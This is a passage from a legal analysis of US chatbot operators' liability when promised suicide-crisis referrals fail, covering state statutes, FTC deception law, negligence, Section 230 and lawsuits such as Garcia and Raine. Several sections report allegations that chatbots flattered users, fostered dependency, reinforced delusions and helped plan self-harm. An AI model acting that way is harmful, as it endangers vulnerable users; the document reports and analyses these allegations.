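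None of these provisions expressly makes it a violation to depart from the published text. New York's RAISE Act does include such a rule, for the largest AI developers' plans for managing severe risks. A developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*. A state with a similar clause in its chatbot law could enforce an operator's promises without arguing about what "maintain" means.

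### Who can sue, and for how much

The Assembly Judiciary Committee's analysis of a July 2025 draft of SB 243 describes an injury in fact as a concrete harm that is actual or imminent. A user can't sue merely because a notice failed to appear, but might be able to sue if they then suffered a mental health episode. The subscriber's self-harm qualifies as an injury, but they would still have to connect it to the missing notice. The law doesn't limit claims to users, so a bereaved parent might also be able to sue.

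A coalition led by the trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce objected that private lawsuits would punish operators for trivial failures, such as a "glitch" that stopped a notice from appearing. The coalition wanted a single enforcer, such as the attorney general. The injury requirement addresses much of this objection, because only people harmed by a glitch can sue over it.

A successful claimant receives their actual damages or $1,000 "per violation", whichever is greater, plus legal fees. The committee assumed that actual damages would almost always be higher. But the law doesn't define what counts as one violation. It could be the inadequate protocol, each conversation without a notice, or each message that should have triggered one. Oregon's law doesn't define this either, and the law firm Baker Botts, in *Oregon SB 1546*, warns that one user's claim there could reach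 tens of thousands of dollars if every message counts as a separate violation.

The subscriber's minimum would be $1,000 or $3,000, and the hospital bill probably exceeds both. In a class action, the method of counting matters much more. If 500 injured users had each sent ten messages that should have triggered a notice, the minimum would be $500,000 if counted by person and $5 million if counted by message.

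Oregon's law probably carries less legal risk than Illinois's biometric privacy law, although Baker Botts compares the two. The Illinois law led to thousands of lawsuits and billions of dollars in settlements, but people could sue under it without any injury beyond the violation itself. Every chatbot claimant has to prove such an injury, and injuries differ from person to person, which makes a class action harder to bring. In 2024, Illinois legislators limited claimants to one recovery each, after the state's supreme court had counted each scan as a separate violation.

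| Law | Who can sue | What they must show | What they can recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Anyone injured | Injury in fact resulting from a violation | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater; legal fees; an injunction |
| California, Adam's Law | Public prosecutors | A negligent or intentional violation | Up to $5,000 per affected child if negligent, $15,000 if intentional |
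| California, Adam's Law | A harmed child, or a parent on the child's behalf | Actual harm from a breach of certain safeguards, including the crisis protocol | Actual damages; legal fees; an injunction |
| Oregon, SB 1546 | Injured individuals | Loss of money or property, or other injury in fact | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater; an injunction; possibly legal fees |
| Washington, HB 2225 | Anyone injured in their business or property | Economic loss caused by the violation | Actual damages, which a court may increase; legal fees; an injunction |
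| Washington, HB 2225 | The attorney general | A violation | Remedies under the Consumer Protection Act |
| New York, Article 47 | The attorney general | A violation | Up to $15,000 per day; an injunction |

New York and Oregon have made opposite choices about who can enforce their AI companion laws. New York's law gives private individuals no right to sue, according to National Law Review's *New York Enacts Legislation Regulating Algorithmic Pricing and AI Companions*, so a bereaved family can't bring a claim under it. New York State Senate's *Section 1703* sets a daily penalty. In Oregon, only private individuals can enforce the law, SB 1546, according to Miller Nash's *Oregon's New AI Companion Law*. The state's attorney general therefore can't use it to act before someone is hurt.

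Washington's law has the strictest verb but a narrow private remedy. HB 2225 makes any violation an unfair or deceptive act under the state's Consumer Protection Act, which allows private suits only for injury to "business or property". Justice Gordon McCloud (2026), in *Montes v. SPARC Group LLC*, confirmed that this excludes personal injury and mental distress. If the subscriber lived in Washington, they couldn't recover damages for the self-harm under this law, and probably couldn't recover the hospital bill.

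Subscribers might recover some of their fees. In *Montes*, a shopper bought $6 leggings after the shop falsely advertised them as reduced from $12.50. The Washington Supreme Court found no economic loss, because she got the leggings she wanted at the agreed price. The result would have been different if the leggings had been objectively different from, or worth less than, what was advertised. An app that often fails to show a promised crisis number arguably fits that description. A court may award up to three times the actual damages, with a cap of $25,000, according to Mondaq's *Washington's New AI Companion Chatbot Law*. But a few months' fees are a small sum even when tripled, and someone who used a free app may have no claim. Washington's law doesn't provide statutory damages, although Gluck's overview lists it among the states that do. The attorney general doesn't have to prove injury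 or causation, so public enforcement is likely to matter more there.

Under Adam's Law (text on CalMatters), penalties depend on the number of affected children. If the invented app failed 200 children, the maximum would be $1 million for a negligent violation and $3 million for an intentional one. Managers who had read the test results and done nothing would struggle to avoid the higher figure. A child who sues over emotional harm must have suffered serious emotional distress. Legislators dropped an express right to punitive damages. Children can sue over the safeguards themselves, but not over an inaccurate child safety policy.

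SB 243 names no public enforcer, but state attorneys general may also act, according to Crowell & Moring's *California’s Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance Burdens on Many Companies*. California's attorney general could use the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets public prosecutors seek up to $2,500 for each violation of another statute.

### Deception of consumers

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits deceptive practices. Under the Federal Trade Commission's 1983 policy statement, a representation or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The Commission doesn't have to prove that the company intended to deceive anyone or that anyone was harmed. Most state consumer laws use similar tests, and Washington's legislature tells its courts to be guided by the Commission's orders.

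In this kind of legal claim, the published protocol is the representation, and the tests are evidence that it is false. The Commission presumes that express claims are material, and a promise about suicide would matter to many users and parents. The Commission has brought many cases over privacy policies, which hardly anyone reads, so a company probably couldn't defend itself by arguing that few people read its protocol page.

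In 2023, for example, the US Federal Trade Commission accused BetterHelp, an online counselling service, of promising to keep users' health information private while sharing some of it with Facebook and other companies for advertising. BetterHelp settled for $7.8 million without admitting wrongdoing. In 2014, the Commission accused Snapchat of telling users that their messages would disappear forever, although recipients had simple ways to keep them.

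BetterHelp could have kept its promise by not sharing the data, but no operator can guarantee that it will notice every suicidal message. Data security is therefore a closer comparison. The hotel company Wyndham said it protected guests' data with industry-standard practices, and the Commission sued after hackers broke into the company's systems three times. The Commission listed basic precautions that it said Wyndham had neglected, such as firewalls and strong passwords, rather than arguing that any theft would make the statement false.

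If the invented company had promised "reasonable methods", a regulator would similarly have to show that its methods were poor. Because it promised "always", one failure makes the statement literally false. The company's best defence is that a user who writes about not waking up hasn't "mentioned suicide". On that reading, the relevant rate is 97%, and the company can argue that no reasonable person expects software to work every time. The passive messages, where the app performs worst, could therefore count against the company under the statute but not under deception law. A regulator would reply that ordinary readers don't distinguish passive from active ideation as clinicians do, and would expect the crisis-line number to appear in both cases.

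Courts treat vague praise such as "We care deeply about your safety" as puffery, a statement too general for a reasonable person to rely on as fact. Many operators' statements fall between puffery and a specific factual claim, such as OpenAI's promise to "strive" for reviews within an hour. That statement would mislead people if OpenAI weren't making a serious effort, but not merely because some reviews took longer. A specific description can also mislead by omission, for example if an operator describes its notice in detail but leaves out a known failure to handle statements of passive suicidal ideation.

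Only the Commission can enforce section 5. For a first offence it usually obtains an order, often lasting 20 years, and can seek civil penalties if the company later breaks it. State attorneys general can also sue under state law. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that eight did so in October 2026. Private claimants under California's Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property because of the deception. The subscriber could try to recover fees but would have to show that they relied on the promise, which would be hard for someone who never saw the protocol page.

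### Negligence

Someone who has suffered serious physical harm will usually need a negligence or product liability claim to recover damages. In negligence, they must prove that the company owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused the injury.

Even the duty can be disputed, because American law doesn't generally require people to prevent someone else's suicide. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the California Supreme Court held that pastors who had counselled a suicidal young man had no duty to refer him to a professional. A chatbot operator could argue that it owes its users no more than the pastors owed him. But the pastors hadn't sold him a product, and no statute required them to make a referral, whereas SB 243 now requires operators to make one.

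The published protocol can help establish a duty through a doctrine called voluntary undertaking. Someone who takes on a task that they should recognise as necessary for another person's safety must perform it with reasonable care, even if they had no obligation to start. They are liable if their carelessness increases the risk of physical harm, or if the harm results from reliance on them. A mother who stopped checking her son's conversations because she had read the 988 promise would have relied on the company. The subscriber, who never read the page, would have to show that the company increased the risk. That is hard, because a user who never sees the notice is in much the same position as if there were no protocol. The subscriber could still argue that the app increased the risk in another way, perhaps by drawing them away from friends who would have helped.

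The protocol also shows that the company knew users might be suicidal and considered a crisis notice practical. The test results show that it knew how often the notice failed. However, courts generally treat a company's own rules as evidence of what reasonable care requires, not as the legal standard. Otherwise, a company with ambitious rules would face more liability than a rival with none. The company could therefore argue that 70% was as good as anyone achieved, if it had evidence about other products.

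A claimant may be able to skip part of this argument through negligence per se, in which breach of a safety statute replaces proof of carelessness. In California, the court presumes negligence if the defendant broke a statute, the breach caused the injury, the statute was meant to prevent that kind of injury, and the claimant belongs to the group it protects. SB 243 seems to fit the last two conditions well, because its referral duty exists to protect users who express suicidal thoughts. But the subscriber still has to show a breach, which again depends on what "maintain" means. The company can also rebut the presumption by showing that it did what a careful operator trying to obey the law would have done, which would be very difficult if it had ignored the test results.

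### Defective products

In a product liability claim, the subscriber argues that the app was defective, and in many states doesn't have to prove that the company was careless. The company may respond that software is a service, not a product, and courts have disagreed on this question.

The most natural claim is defective design. Courts commonly ask whether a safer design was feasible at reasonable cost, and the operator's own protocol can help show whether it was. If the app can show 988 after 97% of explicit messages, the operator can't easily call crisis notices impractical. It can still argue that a detector sensitive enough to catch passive statements would flag too much fiction and too many song lyrics, and that argument is credible if the tests measure false alarms.

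The subscriber could also claim that the company failed to warn users about a known weakness. The promise on the website strengthens this claim, because the company reassured users about the risk instead of warning them. A manufacturing defect is a less likely basis, because it means that a particular item departs from its intended design, as when one bicycle in a thousand has a cracked frame. The missing notice does depart from what the company said it intended, but the fault isn't limited to particular copies, since every user has the same software.

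### Causation and the user's own act

Causation is probably the largest obstacle for anyone who sues over a missing referral. The subscriber must show that the injury probably wouldn't have happened if the app had shown the referral. If a referral would prevent self-harm in one such case out of ten, it probably wouldn't have made a difference to this subscriber, and the claim fails. Yet across 100 such cases, the company's failures would lead to ten avoidable injuries. Some states let plaintiffs recover for a lost chance of a better outcome, but mostly in medical malpractice cases.

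Evidence about the subscriber could make causation easier to prove, for example if they had called a crisis line before when someone gave them the number, or had asked the app where to find help. Causation is also easier to argue if the chatbot encouraged the self-harm, because the claimant can point to something the product did as well as something it failed to do. A claimant suing under SB 243 has the same difficulty proving causation, since the injury must be "a result of" the violation.

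The company will also argue that the subscriber caused the injury themselves. Courts traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate act that broke the chain of causation, but many now make exceptions, especially when the defendant had a duty to prevent it. An operator that publishes a suicide protocol can hardly claim it couldn't foresee suicide. A jury might still hold the subscriber partly responsible and reduce the damages accordingly.

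### False reports and audit summaries

An operator may also misdescribe its protocol to the state. Suppose the invented company files its annual report in California. It correctly states that it issued 40,000 referrals, but its description of the protocol is false because it repeats the website's wording, including "always".

SB 243 has no specific penalty for a false report. An inaccurate report arguably violates the duty to report, but a private claimant would also need an injury caused by the error, and it is hard to see whom a false statement in a report to the state would injure. Prosecutors would have to rely on more general laws. New York's social media law is more explicit. A company that "materially omits or misrepresents required information" in a report faces a penalty of up to $15,000 per violation per day (New York State Senate's *Violations and remedies*).

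The company has a good defence for leaving out the 70% result, because the law's list of permitted contents doesn't include error rates. That defence doesn't cover the false description, because nothing required the company to write "always".

Oregon and Washington require operators to publish their referral counts themselves, so a false number in either state could also deceive consumers. Washington's attorney general could treat an inaccurate disclosure as a violation of HB 2225 without showing that anyone had read it.

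The audits under Adam's Law give the state more evidence. The auditor must describe any material deviation from the law's requirements, and the operator must include those findings in its summary to the attorney general. A responsible officer attests that the summary is accurate, but "not under penalty of perjury". If an operator wrote in its summary that safeguards "generally performed as intended" when the auditor had found a 30% failure rate, prosecutors could seek civil penalties. However, the law sets these penalties per affected child, and it isn't obvious how many children a misleading summary affects.

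An audit may matter more as evidence in other claims. Once an auditor has recorded the failures, the operator can't say it was unaware of them. The attorney general may use the confidential report for enforcement, and a private claimant could ask a court to order the operator to hand over its copy.

### Terms of use

The company may state in its terms of use that the app isn't a crisis service and comes without guarantees, and may require users to take disputes to private arbitration. The arbitration clause is probably the most useful to the company, because it can keep a claim out of open court and often rules out a class action. But it doesn't bind the Federal Trade Commission or a state attorney general, and a child can often cancel a contract that an adult couldn't.

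Disclaimers offer companies weaker protection. A line in the terms saying that safeguards may fail doesn't necessarily correct a prominent promise that they always work, because consumers may read only the promise. Under California's Civil Code, a contract can't excuse a company from responsibility for its own fraud or violations of law, so the terms can't waive SB 243. Daydream's statement that its practices are "not guarantees of any particular outcome" is more useful to the company because it appears alongside the description of those practices and makes the promise itself more modest.

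An operator accused of failing to make a referral might also argue that the user broke the terms by discussing self-harm or evading the safeguards. That defence is weak because the statutory duty begins when a user expresses suicidal thoughts.

### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law from 1996, protects online services from being treated as the publisher of information that someone else provides. This is why people usually can't sue a social network over another user's post. A chatbot's reply is different, because the operator's own system generates it. Under the law, anyone who helps create content, even in part, is its provider. A start-up that builds on another company's model could argue that the replies come from that company, but it probably still counts as a provider if it writes the character and its instructions. The missing 988 notice is the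 operator's own omission, not content from someone else.

YOLO, an anonymous messaging app, promised to unmask users who bullied others but never did so. In the federal appeals court that covers the West Coast, Judge Siler (2024) let the misrepresentation claims in *Estate of Bride v. Yolo Tech., Inc* proceed but dismissed the product liability claims. Section 230 protects companies' moderation decisions, but the court said it "does not immunize them from breaking their promises" (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Yolo App Can’t Shed Misrepresentation Claims Through Section 230*, 2024).

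The following year, the same court ruled for the dating app Grindr, which had said its app was designed to create a safe and secure environment. According to internetcases' *Section 230*, the judges treated that statement as a general description of Grindr's moderation policy, which Section 230 protects, and distinguished it from YOLO's specific promise. A chatbot operator's statement that "We always show the 988 number" is much closer to YOLO's promise. An operator that promised only "a safe space" could rely on the Grindr ruling, if Section 230 applies to chatbots.

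Law professor Eric Goldman thinks the court got the YOLO case wrong. In *When It Comes to Section 230, the Ninth Circuit is a Chaos Agent*, he argues that claimants can now avoid Section 230 by suing over almost anything a company has said about its moderation, even if they eventually lose. He also doubts that YOLO's statements were enforceable promises, and finds the two rulings hard to reconcile. The case never fully tested his objection because YOLO stopped paying its lawyers and defaulted, as he reports in *The YOLO Remand Shows Why the 9th Circuit Should Stop Carving Up Section 230*. A claimant who gets past Section 230 still has to prove that the statement was specific, false and harmful.

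### The First Amendment

The constitutional protection of free speech threatens the chatbot statutes more than the older claims. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposed an early draft of SB 243 partly because the protocol duty regulates speech about particular subjects. Such a law must serve a compelling interest and be narrowly drawn. The group accepted that preventing suicide is probably a compelling interest, but objected that nobody could tell what counts as a legally sufficient "protocol". The enacted law still doesn't define the word, so operators can still raise that objection.

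The Assembly committee was more worried about the annual report. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and moderate controversial kinds of speech. The committee thought the counts of suicidal ideation that the draft of SB 243 required might cause similar problems, and noted that the bill's author wanted to adjust the section in light of the ruling. This may be why legislators dropped the counts, although reports must still describe how operators restrict what their chatbots say about suicide.

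Courts are more lenient about laws that require businesses to state uncontroversial facts. The committee expected courts to uphold the required notice that a chatbot isn't human on this basis, and a notice with a crisis number seems similar.

In negligence and product cases, an operator can argue that a chatbot's replies are protected speech and that damages would punish that speech. This argument is less convincing when the complaint concerns a notice that didn't appear, and weaker still against a deception claim, because the Constitution doesn't protect false commercial statements. A later ruling in the YOLO litigation held that the First Amendment doesn't cover descriptions of content moderation practices, according to Goldman's *First Amendment Doesn’t Apply to Descriptions of Content Moderation Practices*. Even if a court struck down the duty to publish a protocol, the invented company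 would still have to defend its use of the word "always" against a deception claim.

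## What have courts and regulators done so far?

As far as public reports show, no court had held a chatbot operator liable for a user's suicide or self-harm by early December 2026. Most of the record consists of unproven allegations in complaints and the companies' replies. Judges have made only a few rulings, mostly on whether and where cases can proceed. The most important came in May 2025, in a Florida case that the parties later agreed to settle.

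### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide on 28 February 2024 after months of conversations with a character on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, and its two founders, as well as Google and Google's parent company. She claimed product liability, negligence, wrongful death, intentional infliction of emotional distress, unjust enrichment and violation of Florida's deceptive and unfair trade practices law, according to *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* (2025).

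The company had made mostly general promises about safety before Sewell died. Kentucky collected them for its own lawsuit in the Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026). The company wrote in its online safety centre that its product "should never produce responses that are likely to harm users or others", and it banned content that glorifies self-harm. The archived copy that Kentucky cites dates from 24 February 2024, four days before the death. Garcia alleged that the character discussed suicide with her son, and that the app neither directed him to help nor alerted an adult.

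Character.AI announced a pop-up with a suicide hotline on 22 October 2024, the same day that Garcia filed her complaint. She argued that a reasonably safe app would have had such protections from the start. She couldn't easily argue that the company had broken a promise to show the pop-up, because it had only just announced it.

Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the case in January 2025, in a motion that Garcia (2025) later attached to her US Senate testimony. When ruling on such a motion, a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a valid claim. Judge Anne Conway's ruling of 21 May 2025 therefore contains no finding about what the chatbot did or why Sewell died.

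The company argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' words. ABC7 News' *Federal judge allows lawsuit that blames Bay Area company's AI chatbot* (2025) correctly reported that Judge Conway rejected this argument, but its account is incomplete. She accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech. But she wasn't prepared to treat the chatbot's output as speech at that stage, because the company hadn't explained why words assembled by a language model should count. The company could have raised the defence again later, with better evidence.

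Conway also treated Character.AI as a product for claims about its design, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in its conversations. The summary "product, not speech" overstates both parts of the ruling. A claim about a missing crisis notice seems to concern design. A claim that a character encouraged self-harm is harder to classify, since the claimant could blame either the words or the design that produced them.

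Conway dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress and let most of the others proceed, including the deceptive practices claim. Google remained a defendant. According to Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group that represents Garcia, Conway found it enough at this stage for Garcia to allege that Google had given the app significant help and knew of its dangers.

Those allegations never went to trial. On 7 January 2026, court filings showed that Google and Character Technologies had agreed to settle several suits over harm to underage users, including the suicides of two teenagers (Law360's *P.J. v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*). Garcia's suit was one of five, and the terms are confidential, according to *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits* (2026), an article on a class-action website. The companies admitted no wrongdoing. Tech Justice Law still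 listed the case as active in February, so the agreement may have taken some time to complete. Because of the settlement, an appeal court is unlikely to review Conway's ruling, which other judges may follow or ignore.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025 for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). In their complaint, they allege that OpenAI's own detection system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content, with more than 50% confidence in 181 cases and more than 90% in 23. They also allege that OpenAI could block conversations and did so when people requested copyrighted material, but chose not to do so for self-harm.

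If those numbers are right, OpenAI's detection worked at least some of the time, and the failure came afterwards.

OpenAI answered on 25 November 2025. It called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it, and said Adam had told the chatbot that he had recurring suicidal thoughts in the years before he started using it (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025)). The company also argued that he had broken its terms of use, and claimed that ChatGPT had directed him to help more than 100 times. That count includes suggestions to contact "loved ones" and "trusted persons" as well as crisis hotlines, according to the passage quoted by AEI, a Washington think tank, so some of them may not be crisis referrals under the state laws.

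The parents' figures and OpenAI's could both be accurate. ChatGPT could have told Adam to seek help 100 times and still, as his parents allege, helped him plan his death in other replies. An operator required to report referrals for those months could have counted many of these exchanges as evidence that its protocol worked.

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public guide to how its models should behave, also complicates the case. In the May 2024 version, OpenAI told ChatGPT to let users in distress feel heard, offer crisis resources and not end the conversation. It also told the model to refuse to encourage self-harm or give instructions for it. In an amended complaint of October 2025, the parents treat the rule about continuing the conversation as a dangerous weakening of an earlier policy of refusing to discuss the subject. They therefore accuse OpenAI of following one rule, which they consider unsafe,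 while the replies they describe would violate another.

OpenAI published its post about never making "a hard moment worse" on the day the parents sued. Neither Adam nor his parents could have relied on it before his death, so it would be weak support for a deception claim. But his parents can cite OpenAI's admission in the post that safeguards sometimes fail in long conversations as evidence that the company knew about the problem.

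### The coordinated cases against OpenAI

Two legal groups, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, filed seven more suits against OpenAI in California on 6 November 2025. Four came from families of people who had died by suicide. The other three came from people who say ChatGPT drove them into delusions, which their lawyers say led to involuntary commitment, debt and damage to their professional reputations.

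A week later, the seven plaintiffs asked for a single judge to handle their cases together with Raine. OpenAI supported the request, but Adam's parents opposed it, presumably because their case was further along. On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated 12 cases as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* in San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026). Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted 13, probably including one that Murphy left out because he had no sign that the lawyers had given proper notice.

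The order paused all 12 cases until a new judge could take over. Until then, nobody could ask a court to rule on whether the claims were legally sound, the question addressed in the Garcia ruling. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) presents the coordination as a sign that such cases have grown from isolated complaints into large-scale product litigation. That fairly describes the number of cases, but Murphy decided only that they were complex and suitable to be handled together.

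In their petition, the plaintiffs focus on ChatGPT's design. They allege that it fosters dependency by remembering intimate details, imitating human empathy, flattering users, and prolonging conversations. They also allege that it fails to recognise distress. Even a perfectly reliable hotline notice would therefore address only part of their case.

*The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, covers the first eight cases in detail. Five concern deaths, of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. All of these except Raine claim negligence per se, based on California's criminal law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. One of the four also relies on the law against manslaughter. Proving that a company acted "deliberately" through a chatbot will be hard. SB 243 would be a more natural basis, but it wasn't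 yet in force when these people died.

Lawsuits over chatbot harm have multiplied quickly. At the time of a July hearing, OpenAI faced about two dozen suits, and plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50 (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). In June, a Canadian mother sued OpenAI over her daughter's suicide (Law360, *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*). In July, a man with bipolar disorder alleged that a lack of safeguards let ChatGPT deepen his delusions and encourage a suicide attempt (Law360, *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*).

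Three more suits followed on 16 October. One concerns Mathias Habib, who died by suicide at 15 and, according to his family's lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026), had no history of mental health problems. They allege that ChatGPT led him, unprompted, into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. If they are right, the case differs sharply from Raine, because OpenAI couldn't point to earlier suicidal thoughts as another explanation. The risk would also be hard for a crisis protocol to detect, since a classifier that looks for suicidal statements might find few in a conversation about philosophy.

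The lawyers expect all three suits to join the coordinated cases. There appear to be no reports yet of a ruling on the merits of those cases or of a trial date.

### Causation and duty in other courts

One of the coordinated cases concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, in August 2025 and then died by suicide. Her estate alleges that ChatGPT reinforced his delusions about her. According to Fortune (2025), this was the first wrongful death suit over a chatbot to name Microsoft and the first to link a chatbot to a homicide.

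Soelberg's own estate sued OpenAI in federal court, and OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss or pause that suit because it overlapped with the state case. Chief Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026. Daily Journal (2026) reported that he found "substantial doubt" that the state case would settle everything in the federal one. The state court must consider whether ChatGPT contributed to the killing, and the federal court whether it contributed to Soelberg's suicide.

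Judge Seeborg decided only that both cases could proceed at the same time, although Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* makes the ruling sound like a defeat for OpenAI on the substance. Still, his order treats the cause of a user's suicide as a separate question, even when the same conversations allegedly led to another person's death.

A federal court in Florida may decide sooner whether an operator has a duty to act on what users tell its chatbot. A woman whose husband died in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. OpenAI replied in September 2026 that it couldn't have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In October the widow argued that the First Amendment doesn't protect the company (Law360's *Widow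 Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). A decision for OpenAI on the duty to warn wouldn't necessarily help it in suicide cases, because there the person at risk is the user and the company may have flagged the messages itself.

Families filed three more suits against Character.AI and Google in September 2025. In one, the lawyers challenged the app's "safe for kids" rating as well as its design (Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI, Google Sued Again Over Chatbot Harm to Children* (2025)). An age rating is more definite than a promise to take safety seriously, and parents may well rely on it when deciding whether to allow an app.

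### The Federal Trade Commission and New York

On 11 September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to provide information about their companion chatbots: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It asked how they test and monitor chatbots for harm to children, what they tell users and parents about the risks, and how they check compliance with their own rules. The last question comes close to covering whether a company's chatbot behaves as the company has publicly promised.

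The Commission issued the orders under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it study an industry without accusing any company of breaking the law. Such studies can take years. The Commission ordered one on social media and video streaming in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024. The Commission can use what it learns in later enforcement, but none of the lawsuits described here resulted from the chatbot orders.

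New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, wrote to AI companion companies in November 2025 to remind them that the state's law, Article 47, had taken effect. The letter didn't accuse anyone of a violation. Only the attorney general can sue under the law, and she can also investigate an operator privately or settle out of court. It isn't clear whether she has used any of these powers against a chatbot company under Article 47.

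### Kentucky's case against Character.AI

Other states have acted more visibly, using ordinary consumer law. Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character Technologies and its founders on 8 January 2026, a day after the settlement with the families became public. It was the first chatbot harm case brought by a state, according to Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). A month earlier, 42 attorneys general had written to more than a dozen technology companies demanding stronger safeguards.

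The first of Kentucky's five counts is deception. The state alleges that the company presented Character.AI as safe, suitable for children and responsibly moderated while knowing that harmful conversations were widespread. The other counts concern children's data, privacy and unjust enrichment. Kentucky seeks an injunction, the company's profits from the alleged conduct, and $2,000 for each wilful violation.

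Some of the statements it relies on would be much easier to prove false than others. In 2023, co-founder Noam Shazeer said the app would be "super super helpful to people who are lonely or depressed". In October 2025, chief executive Karandeep Anand spoke of the need to "keep building the safest AI platform on the planet". The company can call the first a prediction and the second puffery. The ban on content that glorifies self-harm is more concrete, because a court can compare it with actual conversations, though the company may say that having a rule did not guarantee perfect enforcement.

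The hotline pop-up of October 2024 is the closest thing in Kentucky's complaint to a published crisis protocol. The state says the pop-up responds to "certain phrases" about suicide or self-harm. It calls the pop-up and the changes announced with it insufficient and below the industry's standards, but in that passage it doesn't allege that the pop-up failed to appear when the company said it would.

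Kentucky then argues that certain later interactions couldn't have happened if the company's new controls had worked. This should be the strongest part of the comparison between text and behaviour, but the public can't judge it because the state redacted most details of its examples from January, March and June 2025. The state had agreed to keep the company's documents confidential.

Kentucky's complaint also alleges omissions, for instance that Character.AI never told consumers that its characters would insist they were real or would encourage self-harm. Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* presents the case as a possible model for other states. Alleging omissions could be particularly useful against an operator that publishes very little, since a regulator might find no false statement to quote. No ruling in the case seems to have been reported.

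### Florida and the other states

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, also sued the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. Uthmeier accuses OpenAI of ignoring internal and external warnings and "falsely assuring users it was safe" (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). Quartz (2026) lists ten counts: four for deceptive and unfair practices, two each for negligence and product liability, and one each for fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance.

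Florida uses Adam Raine's death to illustrate the danger to minors, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. OpenAI disputes the family's account of what happened to him and no court has resolved the dispute, so Florida's use of the case doesn't add independent evidence. According to EPIC (2026), a digital privacy group, the state argues more broadly that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, helped users plan killings and gave harmful answers to children who were considering suicide. That argument depends much more on the company's general marketing than on any particular promise about crisis referrals.

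Eight states sued OpenAI in October, accusing it of hurting children and lying to adults. The table shows how prominently misleading safety statements feature in the main cases.

| Case | Claim about misleading safety statements | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | Yes, under Florida's deceptive practices law | Survived a motion to dismiss; agreement to settle, January 2026 |
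| Raine v. OpenAI | Not central; mainly wrongful death, defective product and negligence | Coordinated with other cases, February 2026 |
| Seven suits against OpenAI, November 2025 | Mainly design defects and failure to warn | Coordinated with other cases, February 2026 |
| Kentucky v. Character Technologies | Yes, the first of five counts | Filed January 2026 |
| Florida v. OpenAI | Yes, including four counts of deceptive and unfair practices and one of fraudulent misrepresentation | Filed June 2026 |
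| Eight states v. OpenAI | Yes | Filed October 2026 |

### Claims under SB 243

There appears to be no reported lawsuit under California's SB 243, eleven months after it took effect. An unreported one may exist, since a complaint in a county court can easily go unnoticed. But even the lawyers who filed the three October suits against OpenAI don't mention the statute in their summary of the claims.

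Timing is probably the main reason. The best-known deaths happened in 2024 and 2025, and a court is unlikely to apply the law to conduct before 2026. Claimants also have little to gain from the law's minimum damages when they are suing over a death. The law may be more useful in cases with less severe injuries.

### Which theories have moved cases forward

Design defect is the legal theory that has advanced furthest in court. In Garcia, it survived a motion to dismiss and let the court separate the app from the speech it produced. The defendants agreed to settle less than eight months later. Nobody outside the negotiations knows how much the ruling influenced that decision, since publicity and the prospect of a trial also put pressure on companies. The plaintiffs in San Francisco rely on the same theory, but no judge there is known to have ruled on it.

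Deception has become the states' preferred legal theory. They generally don't have to prove causation under it, which is the hardest part of the families' cases. A deception claim, one among several, also survived a motion to dismiss in Garcia. Outside the chatbot industry, a Kentucky judge refused to dismiss Coleman's case against TikTok, finding enough factual support for the claim that the company's executives had misrepresented content moderation and safety, according to LEX 18.

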